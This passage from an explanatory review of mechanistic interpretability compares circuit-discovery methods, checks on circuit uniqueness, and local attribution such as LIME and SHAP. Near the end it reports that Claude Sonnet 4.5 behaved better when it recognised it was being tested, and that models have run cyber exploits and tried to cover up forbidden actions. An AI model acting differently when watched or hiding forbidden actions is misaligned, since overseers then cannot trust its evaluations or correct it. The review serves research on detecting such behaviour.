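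- changing its answer when an activation outside the planted circuit comes from another input.

The last penalty is their addition to an earlier method. Without it, a model could pass every interchange test on the planted components while other components also influenced the answer, and this happened in their experiments. The collection has 86 models, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified version of the Mary circuit.

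Gupta and colleagues ran five search methods on 16 of the models and measured how well each separated the planted edges from the rest. ACDC did best overall, but its lead over EAP-IG was not statistically significant. ACDC clearly beat a method that trains a mask over nodes, with an effect size equivalent to scoring higher in 74% of random pairings. Earlier comparisons against published circuits had not shown which of those two was better. Plain EAP did poorly, perhaps because these models have very small gradients after training to 100% accuracy on the interchange tests, so its poor result may not apply to models trained in the usual way.

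The planted circuits also depend on the ablation. Components outside them had no effect when Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with values from other inputs or with averages, but some had an effect when they used zeros. Each model does only one small task, whereas a language model does many at once. A search that fails on these models is unlikely to succeed on GPT-2, but success on them is weaker evidence that it will work there.

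### Statistical tests

A faithfulness gap of 0.46 might be small or large, depending on how much the scores vary. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) replaces such judgements with hypothesis tests for three properties of an ideal circuit: the circuit performs like the full model, removing it makes the model lose the ability, and it has no redundant edges.

To test the first property, one can count how often the circuit does better than the full model on a prompt. If the two are equivalent, each should win about half the time. A circuit that wins on 61 of 100 prompts would fail at the usual 5% level, because a fair coin gives a result at least that uneven only 3.5% of the time. To test for redundancy, one can compare the effect of removing an edge with that of removing edges added at random. Other, more lenient tests check only whether the circuit does better than randomly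 chosen ones.

Of the six circuits in the study, the two that programmers had built into their models matched the ideal, while the four from trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees. The docstring circuit passed the test for redundant edges, but in two others about 20% of the edges were unnecessary.

Like other tests of equivalence, the strict tests have the drawback that their result depends on the number of prompts. A poor circuit can pass if there are too few prompts to provide evidence against it, and almost any real circuit will fail with enough prompts, since none matches its model exactly. It is therefore worth reporting the size of the mismatch along with the verdict. The tests also take the circuit as given, so they do not measure how much it would change if the search used other prompts, which Méloux and colleagues did measure.

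### Proofs from mechanisms

All the tests so far use a sample of inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of how the models work to prove a minimum accuracy over all inputs. They studied 151 small transformers trained to output the largest of several numbers.

Running a model on every possible input proves its accuracy without any understanding of how it works. With four numbers from 0 to 63 as input, that takes $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, runs. An explanation of the model allows a shorter proof. If a head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to, it is enough to bound how much attention the smaller numbers can get and how far they can shift the logits. If the explanation is wrong, the resulting bound on accuracy will be poor.

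Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism. More faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. The length of a proof and the strength of its bound can therefore be used together to measure how good an explanation is. Wu and colleagues later used the same idea to compare explanations of permutation networks.

The main obstacle is noise that the explanation does not cover. Suppose a model makes 100 small errors, each adding or subtracting 0.1 at random. Their sum is typically about 1, but a proof with no information about their pattern has to allow for the worst case, which is 10. These allowances accumulate over the steps of the computation and can make the bound useless even when the explanation is nearly right.

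*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses software for verifying neural networks to find circuits that provably agree with the full model throughout a continuous region of inputs, or for a range of replacement activations. It can also prove that a circuit is minimal in a specified sense. These guarantees are much stronger than an average over prompts, but the experiments used image models, and the guarantees do not establish what algorithm the circuit carries out.

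Even small models can be hard to explain. In *AlgZoo* (2026), the Alignment Research Center published a set of networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters each, trained on simple algorithmic tasks, as a challenge to interpretability researchers. One network uses 432 parameters to find the position of the second-largest of ten numbers, and the Center had not fully explained it at release. The modular addition transformer has more than 200,000 parameters but is far easier to describe because of its regular waves.

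## When several circuits explain the same behaviour

Two different circuits for the same behaviour can both pass the tests for faithfulness, completeness and minimality. Although researchers speak of "the" circuit for indirect object identification, a second search often finds other edges that do the task just as well. It is harder to tell whether those edges belong to a different mechanism than to find them.

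### Thousands of explanations for six hidden neurons

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could list the possible explanations of each. Their main example is an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They first ran every subnetwork alone, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. For each of these circuits, they listed the logic gates (such as AND and OR) that fitted each neuron's activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

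They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates and trying to match each gate with every possible group of neurons. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

An even smaller network shows how one circuit can have two interpretations. Let $u = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b)$ and $v = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-\tfrac12)$, let the output be $3u - 4v$, and count any output above ½ as 1.

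| Inputs | $u$ | $v$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One 0, one 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

To interpret $u$ as a gate, we have to decide which activations count as 1. If 1 and 2 both count, $u$ computes OR. If only 2 counts, it computes AND. We have the same choice for $v$. Two accounts therefore fit every row. In one, $u$ is OR, $v$ is AND, and the output is "$u$ and not $v$". In the other, $u$ is AND, $v$ is OR, and the output is "$v$ and not $u$".

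An interchange intervention can decide between them. If we keep both inputs at 1 but replace $u$ with its value when only one input is 1, the output becomes $3 - 6 = -3$, which counts as 0. The account with $u$ as OR predicts 0 and the account with $u$ as AND predicts 1, so the result rules out the AND account. Interchange interventions are a stricter test than comparing activations, but the 159 perfect matches show that they can still leave many candidates.

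When Méloux and colleagues widened the network's hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. The search did not require circuits to be minimal, so it counted a valid circuit with one harmless extra connection as a separate circuit. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so a wrong interpretation has few chances to fail. Networks that learned several gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. The experiment shows that the tests do not guarantee a unique answer, but all the networks were small MLPs, so it does not show how many answers the tests would allow for a language model.

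### Two circuits for the Mary sentences with 96 edges in common

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for competing circuits in GPT-2. They trained a mask to select a few edges that let the model choose the right name when all other edges are set to zero. The training also required the model to fail without those edges. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing edges from earlier circuits.

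| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two circuits share 96 edges, while two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. Across 20 searches, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit. Chen and colleagues found similar pairs of circuits for the docstring task and several grammatical tasks. They conclude that GPT-2 has many mechanisms for each task, all active in normal use.

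The last row of the table casts doubt on this. Removing circuit A leaves all but 96 of circuit B's edges in place, yet the model then does no better than guessing. If circuit B were an independent second mechanism, it should have kept working, unless it depended on the shared edges or the remaining edges interfered with it.

The searches also used a weak criterion, since the right name only had to score higher than the wrong one. Chen and colleagues tried another search method with two goals. The least similar pair of circuits shared 6% of their edges when the circuits only had to get the answer right, and 34% when they had to reproduce the model's whole output distribution. The researchers suggest that the extra overlap comes from edges that preserve the rest of the output and have little to do with the task.

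The smallest circuit found has three edges and gives the right name 86.7% of the time. It runs from the embedding to the first MLP layer, then to the value input of head 10.7, then to the logits. Head 10.7 is one of the negative name movers, which lower the logits of the names they attend to. With its query and key inputs set to zero, the head should attend about equally to every token. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head probably lowers John's logit about twice as much as Mary's. The circuit would then get the right answer by counting names, whereas in the intact model the same head lowers the right name's logit. A circuit that gives the right answer in a heavily ablated model may therefore not show how the intact model does so.

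Chen and colleagues also prove that nearly disjoint circuits exist under certain assumptions, including that the edges' contributions to the output are additive. A large set of edges has so many subsets that some must have almost the same total contribution. If the right answer leads by a wide enough margin, small differences between those totals don't change the model's answer. But this argument would apply even to a model with a single mechanism, so a search could find many faithful circuits by coincidence.

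### Self-repair

Some redundancy is in the model itself. The backup heads in the Mary circuit take over when researchers ablate the name movers, and *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports similar compensation between whole layers. Ablating one attention layer during factual recall led another layer to make up for part of the loss, even in models trained without dropout.

They also found that late MLP layers suppress the model's current top token. As with copy suppression in head 10.7, when an ablation makes that token less likely, these layers suppress it less, which offsets part of the drop.

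If two components can replace each other, a search may keep either one, and small changes in the prompts can determine which one it keeps. The resulting circuits would have different edges even though the model works the same way in each case.

### Different edges can carry out the same computation

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits with different edges behave differently. They used a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five words again. The model should continue with the target word.

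The words came from one of four frequency bands, from rarer to more common, or from a mixture of all four. Running ACDC three times for each of these five conditions in each of five models gave 75 circuits. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5% of their edges on average, and two from different bands shared 36.6%. The difference was small but statistically reliable in all five models, so someone looking only at the edges might conclude that the models use separate mechanisms for rare and common words.

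To test this, Makou and colleagues started with the edges shared by all five conditions, then added the edges they had found for one band and measured how much accuracy improved. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 points on the others, so about 97% of the gain carried over. The lowest share for any model was 81%. Swapping internal states between prompts from different bands worked as well as swapping them within a band.

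A result like this is convincing only if the test can detect a real difference. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on two rules. Depending on the first token, the model either copied a word from the prompt or recalled an answer from a memorised table. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLP layers. Circuits found by the same procedure for different rules shared only 21% of their edges, compared with 79% for repeated searches on one rule. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

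The copying experiment shows that circuits with different edges don't necessarily use different mechanisms. It doesn't show that a model always uses one mechanism per task, because there is little reason for the mechanism to change with word frequency. The circuits also ignore token positions, so the test couldn't detect whether two bands used the same edge at different positions. A smaller replication on subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

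Their experiments also expose a problem with circuit evaluations that keep every outgoing edge of each component in the circuit, including edges the search rejected. Evaluated this way, the edges common to all five conditions reached 51% to 99% accuracy, depending on the model. They reached 12% to 62% when the evaluation kept only the selected edges.

### Different wording can change the mechanism

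Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The prompts came from several templates, which fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but shared almost no edges across groups. Circuits also differed between templates in the indirect-object and greater-than tasks. Since people can express a task in countless ways, Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for it.

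Some of the variation between searches comes from the scoring method. EAP-IG gives each of its $K$ steps the same weight, although an edge's activation may change much more in some steps than in others. Wu and colleagues propose a method called CEAP, which weights each gradient by the actual change in that step:

$$\text{EAP-IG: } \frac{a^K - a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k \qquad\qquad \text{CEAP: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \bigl(a^{k+1}-a^k\bigr)\, g_k$$

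Here $a^k$ is the activation after $k$ steps and $g_k$ is the gradient at that point. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first of five steps and then stays at 1, and the gradient is 2 at the start of the first step and 0 afterwards. CEAP gives a score of 2, while EAP-IG gives 0.4. When Wu and colleagues drew new prompts from the same template, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, but they still differed between templates.

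The copying experiment showed that overlap between circuits is not enough to determine whether two templates need different mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests this by running circuits on prompts from other variants of the same task. Some circuits reproduced the model's behaviour poorly on those prompts, so the differences between circuits affected what they could do. The study also found that a single circuit can combine the mechanisms for two tasks and be about as faithful as separate circuits. A high average score therefore doesn't show that the model treats all the prompts alike. The study proposes grouping prompts by how the model processes them internally before looking for a circuit.

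The Mary sentences may divide in a similar way. Chen and colleagues could not find a good circuit for the full set of sentences when they excluded the edges of their three-edge circuit, but they found good ones when they searched separately on each of the two name orders.

### Components that recur may serve every task

A component could appear in the circuit for every prompt because the model needs it for everything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on six tasks in five models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the highest-scoring 10% of the model's units. They defined a task's circuit as the units selected for at least half of its prompts. The table gives their results with EAP-IG.

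| | Heads and MLP layers | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP layers were consistent across prompts but hardly specific to the task. Ablating another task's circuit reduced performance on addition about as much as ablating addition's own circuit. Neuron circuits were much more specific, but few neurons recurred from prompt to prompt. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits of SAE features behaved much like neuron circuits.

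In one Llama model, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP layers. The same layer could do different work for addition and for science questions, so the overlap is weak evidence that the tasks share an algorithm.

The components in a circuit depended more on the search method than on the task. Circuits found by EAP-IG and relevance patching for the same task shared only 23% of their components, while circuits found by EAP-IG for two different tasks shared 56%.

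### Testing every subset of twelve neurons

In many demonstrations, researchers change a group of neurons and report that the model's answer changed. In Cammarata's essay, for instance, removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examines how much of such a group is necessary, using smaller models and different neurons. A group of twelve neurons has only $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ subsets, so Yavuz tested them all.

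In the first experiment, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options. For each question, Yavuz chose twelve neurons by how much setting them to zero affected the logit difference between the options. Setting all twelve to zero reduced the difference by 27%, while doing the same to twelve random neurons had almost no effect. The combined effect almost equalled the sum of the neurons' individual effects, and setting the group to zero also reduced the difference on rephrased and new questions.

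But when Yavuz replaced the twelve activations with their values from other capital questions, the logit difference changed by at most about 1%. The activations had a typical size of 2.53 and varied by about 0.12 between questions, so setting them to zero removed a nearly constant signal that the model relies on. There was no evidence that the neurons carried information about a particular capital. Yavuz could not have learned this from the comparison with random neurons.

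The second experiment used questions with an intermediate step. To name the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is, a model first has to identify France. Yavuz copied the last-token activations of twelve neurons from a question that asked only for the intermediate answer. The answer counted as flipped if "France" then had a higher logit than "Paris".

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
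|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by the twelve selected neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Flipped by twelve random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Size of the smallest subset that flips the answer | 1–6 | 1–8 | 1–7 |
| Flipped questions with two disjoint subsets that each suffice | 3 | 7 | 7 |

Changing the answer rarely required the full group of neurons. For the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. In 17 of the 28 flipped cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

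Such pairs were more common when the model was less sure of its answer. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the original logit difference was below 4, but in only 4 of the other 13 cases. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the data and describes this result as exploratory.

Additive effects alone can produce the same pattern. Suppose each of twelve neurons lowers the logit difference by 0.5. If the difference starts at 2.75, any six neurons flip the answer, so the twelve can be split into two halves that each suffice. If it starts at 3.25, a flip takes seven neurons, and any two sets of seven must overlap. Each neuron does the same thing in both cases. Disjoint subsets are therefore not evidence of two mechanisms, especially in Yavuz's experiment, where the effects were close to additive.

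The groups were fairly specific to their questions. A group typically lowered the logit difference by 150% to 190% of its original size on its own question, compared with 9% to 18% on other questions. But copying activations from an unrelated question into the group also lowered it by 85% to 92%, so much of the effect came from disrupting the right answer, with or without information about the intermediate answer. The experiment covered only the last token and twelve preselected neurons per question, so it may have missed alternatives elsewhere in the model.

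### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that several explanations can coexist as long as they predict the model's behaviour and help people control it. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the same motion in different terms.

Unlike the two formulations in physics, which make identical predictions, two circuits usually predict different effects from removing an edge. Redundancy also matters for control, because disabling one route to an answer may not stop the model from giving it. Even a purely practical explanation should therefore predict the results of interventions, which will rule out some of its rivals.

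Another response is to set stricter requirements for an explanation. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the smallest circuit could not single out one explanation, and they doubt that one additional node is a good reason to reject a completely different account. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out, or to pass several different kinds of test. When Chen and colleagues required circuits to reproduce the whole output distribution, the circuits disagreed less, but two circuits could still differ in most of their edges.

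Makou and colleagues treat each circuit as a sample from a set of interchangeable circuits and describe what the samples have in common. In the copying task, edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters. In the largest model, all 25 heads with the attention pattern of an induction head were in the part common to all five conditions. The explanation "find the earlier occurrence and copy what followed it" is therefore more stable than any one list of edges.

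This is the most convincing reply, provided the circuits are interchangeable. When circuits for two templates fail on each other's prompts, reporting two mechanisms is more accurate. The dispute over the clock and pizza algorithms shows that researchers can also disagree about how broadly to define a mechanism.

### Checks to run and report

Anyone who reports a circuit can test for most of these problems:

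1. **Repeat the search.** Makou and colleagues recommend at least three runs on fresh prompts, and five for models with a billion parameters or more. Report how much the circuits overlap and which edges recur in most runs. Méloux and colleagues, in their study of resampling, also recommend reporting how much the circuit's faithfulness varies between runs.
2. **Vary the wording.** Search separately on each template, then run each circuit on the other templates' prompts. Combine the templates only if the circuits transfer.
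3. **Change the ablation.** If setting a group to zero has a large effect, replace its activations with values from other prompts of the same kind. If the effect disappears, the group probably supplies a constant.
4. **Keep only the claimed edges.** Restoring every outgoing connection of a selected component tests a larger circuit than the one reported.
5. **Compare with other tasks.** Ablate the circuit for an unrelated task as well as a random set of the same size. If the damage is similar, the circuit may consist of general-purpose parts.
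6. **Look for a rival.** Search again with a penalty for reusing edges. If a second circuit appears, remove the first from the full model and see whether the behaviour survives.
7. **Test subsets of a small group.** Report how many components are enough to change the answer, together with the original logit difference. With up to about twelve components, it is practical to test every subset.

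## Deciding between a circuit analysis and a local attribution

The choice of method depends mainly on the question and on whether the model's weights are available. Finding and checking a circuit is a lot of work just to learn which words mattered in one prompt.

| | Local attribution (LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients) | Circuit analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Question answered | How much did each part of this input contribute to this output, compared with a baseline? | Which internal parts produce this behaviour, and what steps do they carry out? |
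| Access needed | Inputs and outputs for LIME and SHAP, gradients for integrated gradients | Weights and activations, and a way to change activations during a run |
| Computing | Hundreds to thousands of runs per prediction, or 20 to 300 gradient steps | From three passes per contrast pair for a gradient-based search to millions of runs for patching every edge |
| Human effort | Choosing the units and what replaces a missing one | Designing prompts, interpreting each component, and testing the result |
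| Inputs covered | One | A stated set of prompts |
| Form of evidence | The output changes when parts of the input change | The output changes when internal activations change, and the algorithm predicts outputs on new inputs |
| Common mistake | Treating a score as a forecast of what a small change would do | Treating one of several possible circuits as the only one |

Someone who has the weights and wants the mechanism behind a single answer can use an attribution graph, which covers one prompt but traces the model's internal features.

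### Which words drove a closed model's answer

A person who uses a model through a company's interface cannot see its activations, so they cannot do circuit analysis, but they can still use LIME and SHAP. As Molnar points out in *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, a language model is a classifier whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, so the user can apply either method to explain the probability of any one output token.

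Some interfaces don't return probabilities. When Molnar wrote, GPT-5 and Claude gave none, and GPT-4 and Gemini gave only those of the most likely tokens. The user can still record whether the answer changes, but this misses effects too small to change it. The number of calls is a bigger problem, because Shapley values take at least a couple of hundred for one output token. Explaining a six-token answer to an eight-token question means repeating the calculation six times, which gives 48 scores. Molnar suggests grouping tokens into phrases, sentences or even paragraphs and switching whole groups on or off.

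Suppose a shop uses a closed model to answer complaints. A customer asks for help with a bill and adds three sentences: "I was charged twice. I have been a customer for nine years. I am furious." The model sometimes offers a refund and sometimes refers the customer to a manager. The shop sends every combination of the three sentences 100 times and counts the refunds. These numbers are invented:

| Sentences kept | Refunds offered |
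|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Charged twice | 60% |
| Nine years | 10% |
| Furious | 10% |
| Charged twice, nine years | 70% |
| Charged twice, furious | 30% |
| Nine years, furious | 10% |
| All three | 40% |

The Shapley values are 40 percentage points for the double charge, 5 for the nine years and −15 for the anger. They add up to 30, the difference between the first and last rows. But deleting the angry sentence from the full message raises the refund rate by 30 points. The Shapley value for the anger is half that size because it also averages over versions without the double charge, where the anger had no effect. If the shop only wants to know what would have happened without the angry sentence, it needs two of the eight versions. The standard error of the 30-point difference is about 7 points with 100 runs of each version, but would be about 15 with 20 runs, which is too large for a firm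 conclusion.

*Investigating Linguistic Steering* (Malmqvist, 2026) used Kernel SHAP on five models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o mini, which are available only through an interface. The features were 100 common adjectives, such as "academic" and "sarcastic", added to the prompt as instructions. A right answer to a multiple-choice question counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so the method needed no probabilities. With 285 questions and 200 combinations of adjectives for each, the main experiment took 57,000 calls per model. Follow-up experiments brought the total to about 1.4 million calls.

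The effect of an adjective depended on where it appeared. In Llama-3-70B, "sarcastic" had an average score of −0.072 when the instruction came before the question and −0.255 when it came after. Models from different developers ranked the adjectives in almost unrelated orders, while the two OpenAI models had a rank correlation of 0.44. When an open model is studied as a substitute for a closed one, the same words may therefore not matter in both.

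The published figures don't support Malmqvist's further conclusion that a few adjectives account for the vast majority of the effect. On the main set of questions, the ten strongest of the 100 adjectives accounted for 13% of the total in Phi-3 and 29% in Llama-3-70B, compared with 10% if all the adjectives had equal effects. When Malmqvist repeated the analysis on other questions, each model's new ranking was unrelated to its old one. Only one of the top ten adjectives stayed in the top ten, which is the number expected by chance. The effects may depend on the task, as Malmqvist argues, but noise is another likely cause, since each regression estimated 100 slopes from only 200 right-or-wrong answers. Someone explaining a single prompt would get more reliable scores by testing only a handful of phrases and repeating the runs.

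### Which new inputs a small model will get wrong

Suppose a researcher has the weights of GPT-2 small and has to predict which kinds of unseen sentence will make it choose the wrong name. Attributions on the usual Mary sentences don't help much, because they cannot show whether the model avoids a name because it is repeated or because it is the grammatical subject. Only the repetition explanation predicts more errors when an extra sentence repeats "Mary", and Wang and colleagues found that errors rose from 0.7% to 23% in that case.

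A researcher can apply the same reasoning to other behaviours:

1. State the algorithm precisely enough that it gives an answer for any new input, or shows that it has none.
2. Find inputs for which the algorithm's answer is wrong or undefined.
3. Write down the expected errors before running the model.
4. Run the model on those inputs and on matched controls, such as sentences in which the extra text repeats "John".
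5. Check whether a simple rule based on visible properties, such as sentence length, predicts the errors equally well.

The circuit predicted that errors would become more common, but it did not predict a rate of 23% or identify which sentences would have them. Flagging individual errors is a different task, and a classifier trained on the model's activations may do it with less work. If the researcher can generate inputs like the unseen ones, testing the model directly is simpler still, because small models take little compute to run. A circuit is most useful when nobody knows what kind of input to test. For instance, finding that a head averages over open brackets in Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse models suggested testing very long lists.

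### Whether explanations help people predict a model

Researchers can test how useful an explanation is by measuring *simulatability*, which is how well people can predict a model's outputs. In 2020, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal compared five kinds of explanation in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, using models for text and for tables of data. Participants predicted a model's output on new inputs, or how its output would change if the input were edited. LIME improved predictions for tables, but there was no clear evidence that it did so for text. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped.

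Siddhant Arora, Danish Pruthi and colleagues added a harder test in their 2022 paper *Explain, Edit, and Understand*. They asked people to edit hotel reviews to make a classifier less confident in its prediction of genuine or fake. For a classifier based on BERT, people who saw local explanations during training did no better than people who saw none. People did improve when they saw the word weights of a linear model that imitated the classifier across many reviews. Those weights reveal nothing about the classifier's internal mechanism, so the improvement probably came from covering many inputs instead of one.

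People may still find local explanations useful for other tasks. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) credits LIME with helping people judge which of two classifiers is better. Spotting that a classifier relies on an irrelevant word is easier than predicting its answer to a new text.

### Turning a circuit into a written explanation

A list of attention heads is not much use to most people, so Mahale (2026), in *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations*, built a pipeline that turns the Mary circuit into sentences. It has three stages:

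1. Patch the attention heads of GPT-2 small on 50 prompts and select the six with the largest effects.
2. Insert the results into a fixed sentence template, or give them to a language model to write an explanation.
3. Score how faithful the cited heads are to the model's behaviour.

*Sufficiency* is the sum of the cited heads' contributions divided by the original logit difference. *Comprehensiveness* is the share of the logit difference that disappears when Mahale ablates those heads. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two.

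| Heads cited | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six selected by patching | 100% | 22.0% | 36.0% |
| Six random heads | 46.7% | 28.8% | 35.6% |
| Heads selected by attention | 16.7% | 26.6% | 20.6% |

Mahale attributes the low comprehensiveness to backup heads, which is plausible because backup heads also compensated when Wang and colleagues removed the name movers. But removing random heads did slightly more damage than removing the selected ones, and the two F1 scores are almost equal, so the F1 score gives little reason to prefer the circuit-based explanation. The perfect sufficiency score is also weaker evidence than it looks, since Mahale did not run the six heads alone.

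The language model's explanations scored 99% for quality, and the template explanations scored 60%. The score is based on a checklist of five items: whether the explanation names specific heads, gives attention percentages, and mentions the prediction, the indirect object and the subject. The template explanations gave no actual percentages and left out the subject's name, so they met three of the five items. Mahale did not test the explanations on people.

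One generated explanation is that GPT-2 predicts "Mary" because head 9.9 gives Mary 66.5% of its attention and John only 7.0%, "identifying Mary as the indirect object recipient". The percentages may be right, but the quoted phrase suggests that the model recognises grammatical roles, while the circuit evidence is that it detects a repeated name. A reader of this explanation would expect the model to keep choosing Mary when "Mary" is repeated too, and so would miss the known error. Asking people to predict the model's answers to such sentences would be a better test than the checklist.

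### The case for each method

Molnar defends attribution on practical grounds. He argues that mechanistic interpretability has not delivered what people hoped for, especially for users of language models, whereas Shapley values already work with only a model's inputs and outputs. Computing them for closed models is expensive and awkward, but feasible.

Kästner and Crook start from society's need for safe systems. They accept LIME for narrow purposes, but argue that no collection of such methods shows how a system works as a whole or how it will behave in new situations. They want researchers to study AI systems as biologists study organisms, by identifying the working parts and experimenting on them. They acknowledge that this takes much more time and labour, but justify the effort by citing the European Union's AI Act, which requires the people overseeing high-risk systems to understand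 those systems' capacities and limitations.

The main example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. An attribution method can highlight the label, but this does not explain why CLIP relies on it. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which makes the mistake easy to explain and to predict for other labels. This is a good argument for looking inside the model, but a weaker one for trying to understand all of it, since finding one kind of neuron was enough.

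Molnar mostly has different people in mind from Kästner and Crook. The customer with a disputed bill needs an answer about one message, while a regulator needs to know how the system will treat future messages.

### Two laboratories change their priorities

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, explains why the team no longer aims mainly to reverse-engineer models completely. Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy, who worked on the modular addition algorithm and ACDC respectively, co-wrote the post. The team now chooses problems that bear directly on the safety of future AI and measures progress on specific tasks.

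The team was disappointed by the progress of the more ambitious work, including its own. Sparse autoencoders still make significant approximation errors, and self-repair makes interventions hard to interpret. Most existing techniques also work poorly on large models that reason at length and act as agents. The team had expected classifiers built on sparse autoencoders to generalise better to new kinds of data, but they largely did not. It still considers autoencoders useful for discovering things researchers had not thought to look for.

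In Anthropic's safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time, partly because it often recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in activation space associated with this recognition. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Their understanding of the mechanism was very incomplete, but the simple direction worked at least as well as sparse autoencoders. Google DeepMind therefore recommends starting with the simplest method and trying more complex ones only if it fails.

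The team still considers full reverse-engineering one bet among several and doesn't call for it to stop. One commenter on the post objected that scientists rarely know in advance what a major discovery will be good for, and that Newton and Darwin could not have justified their work by its expected benefits within ten years. Another replied that most progress comes from incremental work.

Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later. Its main long-term aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing how models think at other levels of abstraction. Lindsey gives two urgent reasons for the change. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning,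 so reading what they write may become a less reliable way to catch misbehaviour. Models have also carried out cyber exploits against real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and researchers need to investigate why.

In such investigations, Anthropic's researchers often want to know which parts of the context drove a model's decision. Local attribution addresses a similar question, but the researchers can also examine and change the model's activations.

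Cammarata, who considers most neurons readable, is more optimistic about the original goal and proposes using AI agents to test explanations on a large scale.

The laboratories' reasons mostly concern large models. They raise doubts about whether circuit analysis will explain a model much larger than GPT-2 small acting as an agent, but they are not a strong argument against using it to study one behaviour in GPT-2 small.

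### Using attribution to propose and intervention to test

Anyone who has access to the weights can use both methods in sequence. For the Mary sentences, this could work as follows:

1. Score the input tokens on several prompts. High scores for the names suggest contrast pairs that change the names and keep everything else fixed.
2. Use gradient-based scores to shortlist internal components or edges.
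3. Patch the shortlisted parts, along with some that scored low.
4. Propose an algorithm, and test it on sentences for which it predicts a different answer from its rivals.

Only the last step tests the algorithm itself. The first two take little work, and mistakes in them do little harm as long as the researcher treats their results as suggestions.

The user of a closed model can do something similar by editing the prompt. In the refund example, the scores suggest that anger counts against the customer, but the angry sentence also makes the message longer and moves the complaint further from the end. Replacing "I am furious" with a calm sentence of the same length, such as "I am waiting", would help separate these explanations. If refunds rise to about 70%, the anger was probably responsible. If they stay near 40%, the shop should look at the length or order of the message.
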